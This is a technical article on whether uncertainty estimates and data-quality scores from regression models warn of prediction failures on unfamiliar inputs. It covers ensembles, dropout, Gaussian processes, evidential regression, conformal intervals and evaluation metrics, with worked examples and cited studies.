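# Predictive uncertainty and data-quality scores as warnings of failure in regression models on unfamiliar inputs

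## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions are different things

A regression model, or regressor, predicts a continuous number, such as the volume of a heart chamber from an ultrasound image or the amount of rain that will fall on a city. It learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with its true value. In use, it also receives inputs unlike any in training, and its predictions for them may be accurate or badly wrong. Users can't check these predictions right away because they don't know the true values.

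Researchers have therefore looked for warnings that don't require the true value. The two warnings here are the model's own uncertainty and a data-quality score, neither of which measures the error itself. The uncertainty has an aleatoric part, the spread in the true value that would remain even with full knowledge of the process behind the data, and an epistemic part, which comes from not knowing that process and which more data or a better model could reduce. The data-quality score measures how well an input fits the training inputs, and is computed without the target or the predictive model.

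### Risk, regret and tolerance

A loss function measures the error of each prediction. The common choices in regression are the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, and the squared error, (y − f(x))², where f(x) is the prediction for input x and y is the true value. A classifier fails when it assigns the wrong label, but a regressor's prediction is almost always off by some amount, and Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *PAGER*, note that the permissible error varies from one use to the next. For example, one of the benchmarks that Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) assembled in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* involves counting cells in a microscope image. A count that is off by five in 150 is good enough to see whether a culture is growing, but may be useless for a test with a strict cutoff. A failure is therefore a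 prediction whose error exceeds a tolerance that someone has chosen.

The true value can also vary between occasions with identical inputs. The risk at an input is therefore the expected loss over all the true values that could occur with that input. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) split this risk into two parts in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The Bayes risk, or aleatoric part, is the risk that even the best possible predictor would have with full knowledge of the process that generates the data. The regret is the rest of the risk.

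Under squared loss both parts have a simple form. Write μ for the mean of the true values at x. Then y − f(x) = (y − μ) + (μ − f(x)). Squaring this and averaging over y removes the cross term, because y − μ averages to zero, and leaves

risk = variance of y + (f(x) − μ)²

The variance is the Bayes risk, and the squared distance between the prediction and the mean is the regret.

APPA-REAL, a data set that Paplhám and colleagues use, contains several people's guesses of the age of each face. If half the guesses for one face are 28, half are 32, and the model predicts 33, the squared errors are 25 and 1, so the risk is 13. The best prediction is 30, which has a squared error of 4 either way, so the Bayes risk is 4 and the regret is 9. Under absolute loss, the prediction of 33 has a risk of 3, of which 2 is Bayes risk and 1 is regret. With a tolerance of four years, 33 fails whenever the guess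 is 28, while 30 never fails. With a tolerance of one year, 30 fails every time, so even a perfect model can fail where the noise is large compared with the tolerance.

Across the methods that Paplhám and colleagues compared on the real APPA-REAL guesses, the median share of risk due to regret was 35–37% under absolute loss. No improvement to the model would have removed the rest. They could separate the two only because each face had several guesses. With a single guess of 28, we would see an error of five years but couldn't tell how much of it was noise and how much was avoidable.

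### What counts as unfamiliar

Thiagarajan and colleagues sort inputs into three regimes. The training distribution could have produced an in-distribution input. An out-of-support input comes from the same space as the training data, but from a region or a combination of features that training did not cover. If a factory's training data contain only small light parts and large heavy ones, a small heavy part is out-of-support, although neither its size nor its weight is new. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in their strict sense, comes from a different input space.

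Most authors use OOD more widely, for any input from a different distribution than the training data, and they define that difference to suit their field. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that in image classification OOD usually refers to a change of meaning, such as a new kind of object, and it leaves the exact definition of "distribution" to the application. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of weather models, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) call an event OOD when at least one variable exceeds every value in the training data for that place. A news item from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), where part of the *PAGER* team worked, loosens even the strict scheme by describing out-of-support as "data similar to training data".

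The wide sense describes only where an input came from, so the input may still lie in the middle of the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 OOD tests by withholding, for example, every material that contains a given element. In most of these tests, the withheld materials lay in regions that the remaining data covered well.

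Familiarity concerns only the inputs, but the relation between input and target can also change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs while each input keeps the same distribution of true values. In a concept shift, according to *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), that distribution changes for at least some inputs. In one task from Gustafsson and colleagues, a model estimates household wealth from satellite images, and the training and test images come from different African countries. New landscapes are a covariate shift. If the same kind of roof also goes with a different level of wealth in the new countries, there is a concept shift too. Concept shift can raise the risk even when the inputs look exactly as they did before.

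The distinction is not well defined outside the training data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of a changed relation has no definite value outside the support of the training distribution, that is, at points with a neighbourhood that has zero probability under that distribution. Training does not determine a distribution of true values there, so the new distribution of true values cannot be compared with it. They instead pair new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the true values across the pairs, which requires labels for both sets of inputs.

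### Four cases

Inputs can be familiar or unfamiliar and predictions accurate or wrong, and all four combinations occur in practice. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet trained on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained without any sample that had a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. It forecast ordinary weather and weak cyclones about as well as the version trained on the full data, an example of accurate predictions on familiar inputs.

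The model was badly wrong on Category 5 storms. All its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 had the storm weaken at first, and they kept the minimum pressure above 980 hectopascals for five days, although a Category 5 storm has a minimum pressure below 970. The forecasts described a moderate cyclone and contained no sign of the error. Another version, trained with the same number of samples removed at random but with the strong storms kept, did fine, so the smaller training set did not cause the error.

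Drug chemistry provides the best examples of wrong predictions on familiar inputs. An activity cliff is a pair of nearly identical molecules with very different potency. Dablander, Hanser and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction*, show one for factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting, where adding one hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom) makes the molecule almost a thousand times as potent an inhibitor. If the weaker molecule is in the training data, the stronger one will look familiar. Cliffs were not rare in the factor Xa data, which contained about one pair of similar molecules with a potency gap of at least a hundredfold for every eight with a gap of tenfold or less. van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 methods on 30 drug targets,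 and all of them did poorly on these molecules. In June 2026, *Accurate prediction of activity cliff compounds based on bioactivity profiles* still rated the accuracy of predicting cliffs from chemical structure as low or moderate when no test data leak into training.

Accurate predictions on unfamiliar inputs are common too. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in twelve hours to the area around Dubai, where the maximum in the training data of current AI weather models was 33 mm. Two of those models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Wind and humidity were each extreme but within their local range, while the moisture flow they produced together was new to the region. Sun and colleagues attribute the success to similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, which were in the training data. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not retrain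 the models from scratch without those storms. In the materials tests, ALIGNN, a neural network for crystal structures, predicted formation energies with an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85% of the withheld elements. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were among the exceptions, and for hydrogen and fluorine every model that Li and colleagues tried erred in the same direction.

A third weather model, FuXi, was trained on the same archive but predicted less than 33 mm for the Dubai storm. The storm was about equally unfamiliar to all three models, so a score that depends only on the input and the training data cannot distinguish FuXi's failed forecast from the two that held up. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes more generally that the training distribution alone defines a perfect OOD monitor, regardless of which model is being monitored.

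Users need a detector that separates accurate predictions from wrong ones. A detector can miss a failure by passing a bad prediction, or raise a false alarm by flagging a good one. A score that measured only familiarity would miss the activity cliffs and raise a false alarm over GraphCast's forecast for Dubai. Data-quality scores such as Data-SUITE are open to the same objection because they are designed not to depend on the predictive model. The model's own uncertainty does depend on the model, and is often measured as disagreement within an ensemble (several models trained for the same task). But it is also a proxy, since predictions can agree closely and all be far from the truth.

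### Conformal intervals and three yardsticks

Conformal prediction works from observed errors instead. The split version sets aside part of the labelled data as a calibration set, trains the model on the rest, and records the absolute errors on the calibration set. These errors are used as non-conformity scores, which measure how badly an example fits what the model learned. For 90% intervals with n calibration examples, one takes the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1) from the smallest, rounded up, and extends every new prediction by that amount in both directions. With 19 calibration images in the cell-counting task, this is the 18th smallest error. If it equals 4 cells, a prediction of 120 becomes the interval from 116 to 124. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out the proof of the 90% coverage. If the new example and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, meaning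 that every ordering of the twenty is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to take any of the twenty ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that this guarantee holds even for a very poor model and a small sample, though the poor model gets wide intervals. But the 90% is an average over inputs. If easy and hard images are equally common, a method that succeeds on 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones satisfies it. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) states that no method can guarantee 90% at each input with finite intervals without further assumptions. The guarantee also no longer holds when the calibration and new data are not exchangeable. If the calibration images contain 50 to 150 cells and the new ones up to 200, the errors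 on the crowded images need not follow the same distribution as the calibration errors. The basic version also gives every input an interval of the same width, so it cannot identify the risky ones, but other non-conformity scores produce widths that vary.

To see how researchers grade such methods, suppose a model counts the cells in five new images, with these uncertainty scores and errors:

| Image | Uncertainty score | Error (cells) |
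|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 |
| D | 0.9 | 5 |
| E | 0.6 | 20 |

Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. Intervals of 4 cells either side contain the true value for A, B and C, so coverage is 60% against a target of 90%, and the intervals are overconfident. Coverage does not depend on which images the intervals missed, and it can reach 100% if the intervals are too wide to be useful.

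Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares the order of the scores with the order of the errors. It is 1 when the orders match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an input's two ranks. Only D and E are out of order here, each by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Even with this high correlation, someone with time to recheck only one image would pick D and leave the error of 20 uncorrected. Thiagarajan and colleagues criticise the measure on similar grounds, because one overall figure can hide poor performance in a particular range of risk.

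AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a yes-or-no label for each input. With failure as the label, it is the probability that a random failure has a higher score than a random good prediction, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average. At a tolerance of 4 cells, D and E are the failures and both score above A, B and C, so the AUROC is 1. At a tolerance of 10 cells, only E fails, and it scores above three of the four good predictions, so the AUROC drops to 0.75 even though the model and scores are unchanged. Benchmarks for OOD detection use a different label, whether the input came from another distribution. A high AUROC on such a benchmark is evidence about failures only to the extent that the unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong.

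## Epistemic uncertainty: what disagreement between models detects and misses

The most common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble, measured as the spread of its members' predictions.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose each member of an ensemble outputs a predicted mean and a predicted variance, which describes how far the true value is likely to lie from that mean. Now pick a member at random and draw a value from its predicted distribution. By the law of total variance, the variance of a value drawn in this way is

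total variance = average of the members' predicted variances + variance of their predicted means

When each member of an ensemble predicts a mean and a variance, the average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. For example, three members might predict means of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 and variances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The variances average 0.05. The means average 2.2, and their variance is (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²)/3, or about 0.027. The total variance is about 0.077, roughly a third of which is epistemic.

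Three members are a small sample of the models the same training could have produced, so they understate the spread. Multiplying the estimate by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of members, corrects this on average and gives 0.04 here. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the same correction to pairs of language models, where it doubles the estimate.

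Both terms depend only on the members' outputs. If a fault in the training data had raised all three means by 10, the epistemic estimate would still be 0.027.

### Four ways to produce an estimate

Deep ensembles apply the formula directly. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed them as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. The method is to train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and then compare the outputs. Training pulls the networks towards the same values at the training inputs but not elsewhere, so the spread of their outputs should widen with distance from the data. *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) tested five estimators on a network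 that replaces part of a computationally demanding fluid simulation. It used an ensemble of six networks because the benefit of adding more usually levels off at around five.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. It normally stops when training ends, but here it continues while the same input is passed through the network perhaps 30 times. The variance of the predictions is the epistemic estimate. Each pass uses a different subset of the units, and the predictions should agree where training has fitted the network and diverge elsewhere. How far they can diverge depends on the dropout rate, which researchers choose partly to protect accuracy. Ebert and colleagues chose 0.001, while other studies discussed below use 0.2 and 0.5.

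A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. After conditioning on the training data, the remaining variance at a new input x* is

k(x*, x*) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, c holds those between x* and each training input, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance. With the popular radial basis function kernel, s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the covariance fades with the distance d between two inputs at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. For a single noise-free training point, the formula reduces to s²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). The estimate is 22% of its maximum at half a length scale from the point, 63% at one length scale and 98% at two.

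A Gaussian process is built so that its uncertainty grows away from the training data. Once the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the new input lies relative to the training inputs. The training targets don't affect it, so it is the same whether the function is smooth or jagged. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) reports that Gaussian processes always gave high uncertainty on out-of-distribution data, while Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks failed to do so in a two-dimensional example. The length scale still determines what counts as far from the data. Ebert and colleagues chose theirs by searching for the best separation between familiar and unfamiliar data, which a user with no examples of the unfamiliar data could not do. Even after this tuning, a simple, steady flow between two plates received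 a higher uncertainty than random noise.

Evidential regression uses one network and one forward pass. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which together describe a distribution over the possible means and variances of the true value. The prediction is γ, the aleatoric estimate is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic estimate is β/(ν(α − 1)). With α = 5, β = 0.2 and ν = 2, the aleatoric estimate is 0.05 and the epistemic estimate is 0.025. The parameter ν works like a count of imaginary observations, so doubling it halves the epistemic estimate. During training, a penalty discourages high values of ν where the error is large. ν is meant to be low far from the training data too, but there are no training examples there to make it low.

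### From distance to disagreement to error

The case for using these estimates as failure warnings has three premises:

1. Training determines a model's predictions near the training inputs but leaves them free far away.
2. Models that are free to differ will disagree.
3. Where models disagree, error is likely.

If low disagreement is to count as an all-clear, the converse must hold too, and models that agree must be right.

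The third premise has a solid core. Under squared loss, if one compares each prediction with the mean of the true values at that input,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of the members

Suppose the true mean in the earlier example is 2.2. The members' average squared error is then 0.027, all of it from their spread, and their average prediction has no error. If the true mean is 3.2, the members' average squared error is 1.027, of which 0.027 is still the spread and 1 is the squared error of their average prediction. Disagreement therefore proves that the members' average squared error is above zero. But the user normally receives the average prediction, and averaging has already removed the part of the error that comes from the spread. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the error of language models in the same way and call the two parts visible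 and invisible. The spread is a useful warning of error in the average prediction only if both parts tend to be large on the same inputs.

Ensemble members can easily share an error, since they usually have the same architecture, data and regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting noise). Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every member is a straight line. With enough data, all the members converge on the line y = x − 1/6. At x = 3 they all predict about 2.83, but the true value is 9. They agree even this far from the data because fitting a straight line on the training range fixes its predictions everywhere else. Neural networks are far more flexible, but they also favour some functions over others, and members of the same ensemble tend to share this bias.

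Models can also share an assumption about the noise. In *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021), Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to data with two possible outcomes for each input, as when a lane splits and a car can steer left or right. The network modelled the outcomes for each input as a single bell curve of fixed width. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty vanished within the training range because it had correctly identified the mean. The mean is the best possible prediction under squared loss, but it would steer the car between the lanes.

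Ensemble members' predictions away from the training data depend on the prior over functions, meaning which functions the method favours before training. A Gaussian process specifies this prior explicitly in its kernel, but in a deep ensemble it is implicit in the architecture and the random starting weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) works out the consequences for linear models. In a simple case, the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has input (1, 0) and true value 3. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value, so each member predicts 3 + 2w₂ at the input (1, 2). The variance of these predictions is 0.04 if the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4 if they have a standard deviation of 1, even though the data and the fit are identical.

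In the same toy model, an ensemble can extrapolate accurately even when its members disagree widely. If the true relation is 3x₁, the true value at (1, 2) is 3, and the average of a large ensemble is also 3, however widely its members scatter. If the true relation is 3x₁ + 5x₂, the true value is 13, but the members scatter by the same amount.

Young proves the general result for linear models with more weights than training examples and noise-free data. The ensemble's variance equals the squared starting scale, α², times the squared length of the part of the input outside the span of the training inputs. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance has the same form with τ in place of α, so the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the median deviation from the formula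 was 1.9%, and the estimate was correct only when α was equal to τ. In this setting α rescales the variance of every input equally, so a wrong α preserves the ranking of inputs by uncertainty but makes interval widths and fixed alarm thresholds unreliable.

Young also questions the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. If a hidden switch sets the outcome in one region, and a second region with plenty of training data carries no information about the switch, then more data from the second region will not reduce the uncertainty in the first. A single observation from the first region may be enough to settle it. Out-of-support inputs can pose this problem. Young trained eight small networks on a classification version of it until each had learned the best available answer, a 50–50 prediction. Their disagreement dropped from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the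 true epistemic term remained at 0.368. Total uncertainty was still high, but almost none of it was labelled epistemic.

### Five sources, and a function the ensemble misses

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, argue that existing epistemic estimates are incomplete by construction. They begin with the classical split of the expected squared error, averaged over training sets and random seeds, into noise, squared bias and variance. The bias is the gap between the truth and the average of all the models that the procedure could have produced. The variance is the scatter of those models around their average. The noise is aleatoric, and everything else is epistemic, including the bias. Adding the possibility of a shift between training and use, they arrive at five sources:

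| Source | What it is | Which estimates respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best model in the chosen family differs from the truth | None based on disagreement |
| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularisation pull the average trained model away from the best one in the family | None based on disagreement |
| Data uncertainty | Another training sample would have given another model | Bootstrap ensembles, in part |
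| Procedural uncertainty | Other starting weights or another data order would have given another model | Deep ensembles, and to varying degrees most other methods |
| Distributional uncertainty | The data in use follow a different distribution than the training data | Distance-based methods, implicitly |

A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random resample of the data. The members of a deep ensemble all have the same training set, so the ensemble captures only procedural uncertainty, which comes from randomness in training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same point and splits the bootstrap estimate into a part from data sampling and a part from training randomness. Bayesian methods are meant to estimate a full distribution over the weights, but the practical approximations often cover only the region around a single solution.

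For flexible networks Jiménez and colleagues expect the approximation error to vanish, so estimation bias is their main concern. Their running example is the one-dimensional function

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

where the noise has variance x⁴ and x lies between 0 and 1, with most of the points towards the right. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the sine runs through more than seven full cycles and there is hardly any noise. To the right of 0.4 the curve declines gently while the noise grows. A good epistemic estimate should be high on the left, where the function is hard to learn, and low on the right.

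The deep ensemble had ten members, each with four hidden layers of 100 units. Its mean failed to follow the oscillations on the left. Regularisation had pushed every member towards a similar smooth curve, so the epistemic estimate stayed low there, and the model's predicted noise accounted for much of the error. The left side was sparsely covered but inside the training range, so the ensemble did not fail because the inputs were unfamiliar.

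Because they knew the function, Jiménez and colleagues could also measure the variance that an estimator ought to report. They drew 20 training sets, trained ten networks on each, and took the variance over all 200 as a reference. The averages over the test inputs, for training sets of 100 and 500 points, were:

| Method | Epistemic estimate, 100 points | Epistemic estimate, 500 points | Bias, 100 points | Bias, 500 points |
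|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.172 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.269 | 0.168 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 0.097 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |
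| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |

The last three rows are approximations to a Bayesian network. With 100 points, the deep ensemble's epistemic variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Its bias of 0.147 corresponds to a squared error of at least 0.022, three times that estimate. Five times as much data nearly halved the estimate but removed only a third of the bias, so the ensemble's confidence grew faster than its accuracy. At 100 points, the evidential network had the largest bias and the lowest estimate. Its estimate rose with more data, although epistemic uncertainty should by definition fall.

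The paper concludes that all the methods systematically give estimates below the reference, and advises users to treat them as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. Its own averages don't quite support this. With 100 points, variational inference gave almost twice the reference variance, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 50 times and the Laplace approximation 100 times. The paper attributes the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the function, which may be right, but it still means that users can't rely on the estimates as lower bounds.

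A second experiment used 1.2 million New York taxi trips, with the logarithm of the duration as the target. The researchers split the training data into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The variance over all 500 networks averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave a variance of 0.0083, and its estimate was below the 500-network variance on 70% or 80% of the test trips (the paper gives both figures). Most of the gap disappeared when the ensemble was compared with the procedural part alone. Data uncertainty, which deep ensembles leave out, made up only about a quarter of the variance. In the synthetic example, bias was a larger omission than data uncertainty.

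### Do larger models stop disagreeing?

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks disagreed less, although they can fit the same data in more ways and so would be expected to disagree more. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and separately networks with Monte Carlo dropout, to classify images, varying both the width of the networks and the amount of data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the epistemic estimate fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was lowest for large networks with little training data, where it should have been highest. Accuracy did not suffer, but the epistemic estimate from these networks separated familiar from unfamiliar images worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5. The estimate was also worse than chance for small networks with a lot of data, but it worked well for large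 networks with a lot of data.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation based on averaging. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of M independently trained networks, the variance between members is 1/M of the variance between single networks, so with M = 64 less than 2% of it remains. Kirsch fitted a sine curve to four training points with ten of these sub-ensembles. As the sub-ensembles grew from one network to 64, the disagreement between them faded, even far from the training points, although the individual networks still disagreed as much as ever. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal units in a similar way. In support, Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network trained on MNIST and found that their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble, but does not regard this as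 proof of the mechanism.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) theoretically analyses regression ensembles of random feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer learns. The models have more features than training examples and little or no regularisation. The average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared change in a prediction from replacing a member with the infinitely wide model. This variance measures the effect of extra capacity, and it must shrink as the members get wider, even if the infinitely wide model is wrong. The paper cites experiments from 2022 in which the predictions of an ensemble of four networks correlated strongly with those of a single network four times as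 wide, including on unfamiliar data.

Later work confirms that disagreement shrinks as models grow, though sometimes too gradually to be called a collapse. In 72 comparisons between public language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement fell as a power of the parameter count, with exponents between about 0.12 and 0.20, and that the error the members shared fell faster. For one family of models, the fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement to 69% of its former value and shared error to 58%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of the error as models grow, although the exact figures depend on an estimate of how predictable text can be at best. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text. The exponents may not carry over to regression, because these are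 language models with a different loss.

Factors other than size can also cause low disagreement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles of graph networks, which operate on nodes and the links between them, disagree very little even with standard architectures. The members end up with different weights but compute nearly the same function.

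A smaller spread isn't necessarily a worse warning. In Kirsch's MNIST experiments, the uncertainty estimates dropped as the networks widened, while the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose slightly. Detection depends on the order of the scores, as with the starting scale in Young's linear models. However, someone who sets an alarm threshold on a small model and keeps it for a larger one will get fewer alarms even when the inputs are just as unfamiliar.

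### What more diversity and better priors recover

Some of the researchers who reported the collapse attribute it to how ensembles approximate epistemic uncertainty, not to the principle of measuring it by disagreement. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) argue that the members of an ensemble are a poor sample of the models compatible with the data. They add a term called conflictual loss to the training loss and report that it restores the expected behaviour without harming accuracy or calibration.

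Ordinary ensembles have also succeeded in some regression tests. Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, forecast weekly deliveries of industrial gas from 29 time series covering seven years. They divided the series into groups with low, medium and high variability, then removed 98% or all of one group's training data. The experiment they describe in most detail removed 98% of the medium group's data. Errors on that group rose, and so did the epistemic share of the uncertainty for deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and random forests, while the predicted noise stayed about the same. Across eight variants of the test on real and synthetic data, ensembles and dropout passed in almost all configurations and evidential regression failed in almost all. Every method had difficulty when the missing group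 was the one with low variability.

Ebert and colleagues got more encouraging results from evidential regression on their flow data after adjusting some of its parameters to widen the separation. The two findings are compatible if the method works only when its tuning depends on the unfamiliar data. Jiménez and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which regularisation strength largely determined the method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

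How one creates the diversity matters a great deal. Training each member on a resample of the data, to capture the missing data uncertainty, barely changed the estimate in the experiments of Jiménez and colleagues. It was 0.006 against 0.007 for the ordinary ensemble on the sine function with 100 points, and 0.0082 against 0.0083 on the taxi trips. Each resampled member had only 60% of the data. Shortcuts that need less computation do worse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that when members share the early part of their training, their disagreement falls predictably the later they branch off. This counts against methods that generate variations around a single trained network.

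The right prior can correct the scale of the estimate. In Young's linear setting, an ensemble gives exactly the right variance if its starting weights have the same spread as the true weights. Young also cites earlier work showing that ensembles become true posterior samples if the starting weights come from the prior and an anchoring term ties the members to them. But nobody knows the right spread for a deep network. Sampling the weights more thoroughly does not always help either. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) describes uncertainty about weights that the data cannot identify, which such sampling should capture and deep ensembles represent only in part. Young points out that this kind of uncertainty concerns the weights and does not affect the predictions.

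The sine function also gives a rough idea of the limits. With 500 training points, variational inference gave an epistemic estimate of 0.009, compared with 0.004 for the deep ensemble and 0.013 for the reference. It therefore recovered over half of the variance the ensemble missed, but its bias was nearly the same, at 0.097 compared with the ensemble's 0.100.

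## Aleatoric uncertainty: predicted noise away from the training data

An ensemble's aleatoric estimate is the average of the variances its members predict. Training data usually contain only one true value per input and rarely include variances, so each network has to estimate the noise from its own errors.

### Learning a variance from errors

A mean-and-variance network has two outputs for each input x, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which treats the true value y as a draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

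½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Increasing the predicted variance shrinks the error term but raises the log term. If the error is 0.2, the loss is −0.30 for a predicted variance of 0.01, −1.11 for 0.04 and −0.79 for 0.16. The loss is lowest at 0.04, which is the squared error. A network that can't adjust its variance separately for every example learns to predict the average squared error over similar inputs.

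Quantile regression also estimates the noise, but without assuming a bell curve. The network can output, for example, a 5% and a 95% quantile, the values that y should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. For a quantile q at level τ, the loss is τ(y − q) if y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. At the 95% level, raising q slightly lowers the loss by 0.95 per unit for every true value above q and raises it by 0.05 per unit for every one below, so the loss is lowest when 95% of the values lie below q. The distance between the two quantiles is the noise estimate. It has the same weaknesses as a predicted variance, because a model that is too rigid has to widen the band to cover its own misfit, and no data constrain the band outside the training range.

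### How bias becomes noise

Suppose that at some input the noise variance is v and the predicted mean is off by a bias b. The average squared error there is v + b², so the average loss for a predicted variance s is

½ log s + (v + b²) / (2s)

Its derivative with respect to s is 1/(2s) − (v + b²)/(2s²), which is zero only when

s = v + b²

With a noise variance of 0.01 and a bias of 0.5, the best variance to predict is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26. This is 26 times the true noise variance, and 96% of it is model error that a better model could remove. Jiménez and colleagues give the same formula in their appendix, but the version in their main text counts the noise twice and would give 0.27.

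More data does not always correct the mistake. In their sine example, more data improved the noise estimate on the right, where the curve is easy to learn, but the estimate stayed too high on the left. They suggest this is plausibly because the data there lay roughly evenly above and below the network's overly smooth curve, as noise would.

The predicted variance of 0.26 is a badly wrong estimate of the noise, but it is exactly the expected squared error. The predicted variance is therefore a reasonable guide to the size of the error when there is enough training data nearby, though not to its cause.

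### Where no data hold the variance in place

The loss is a sum over training examples, so it does not fit the predicted variance to the model's errors in regions without training data. The predicted variance there is an extrapolation, just like the predicted mean.

For example, suppose the logarithm of the predicted variance is a straight line in x, and the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the noise variance rises from 0.01 to 0.04 over that range, the predicted variance quadruples with each unit of x and reaches 0.64 at x = 3. If the noise variance falls from 0.04 to 0.01 instead, the predicted variance at x = 3 is about 0.0006. The input is equally unfamiliar in both cases, and neither predicted variance depends on the model's error at x = 3.

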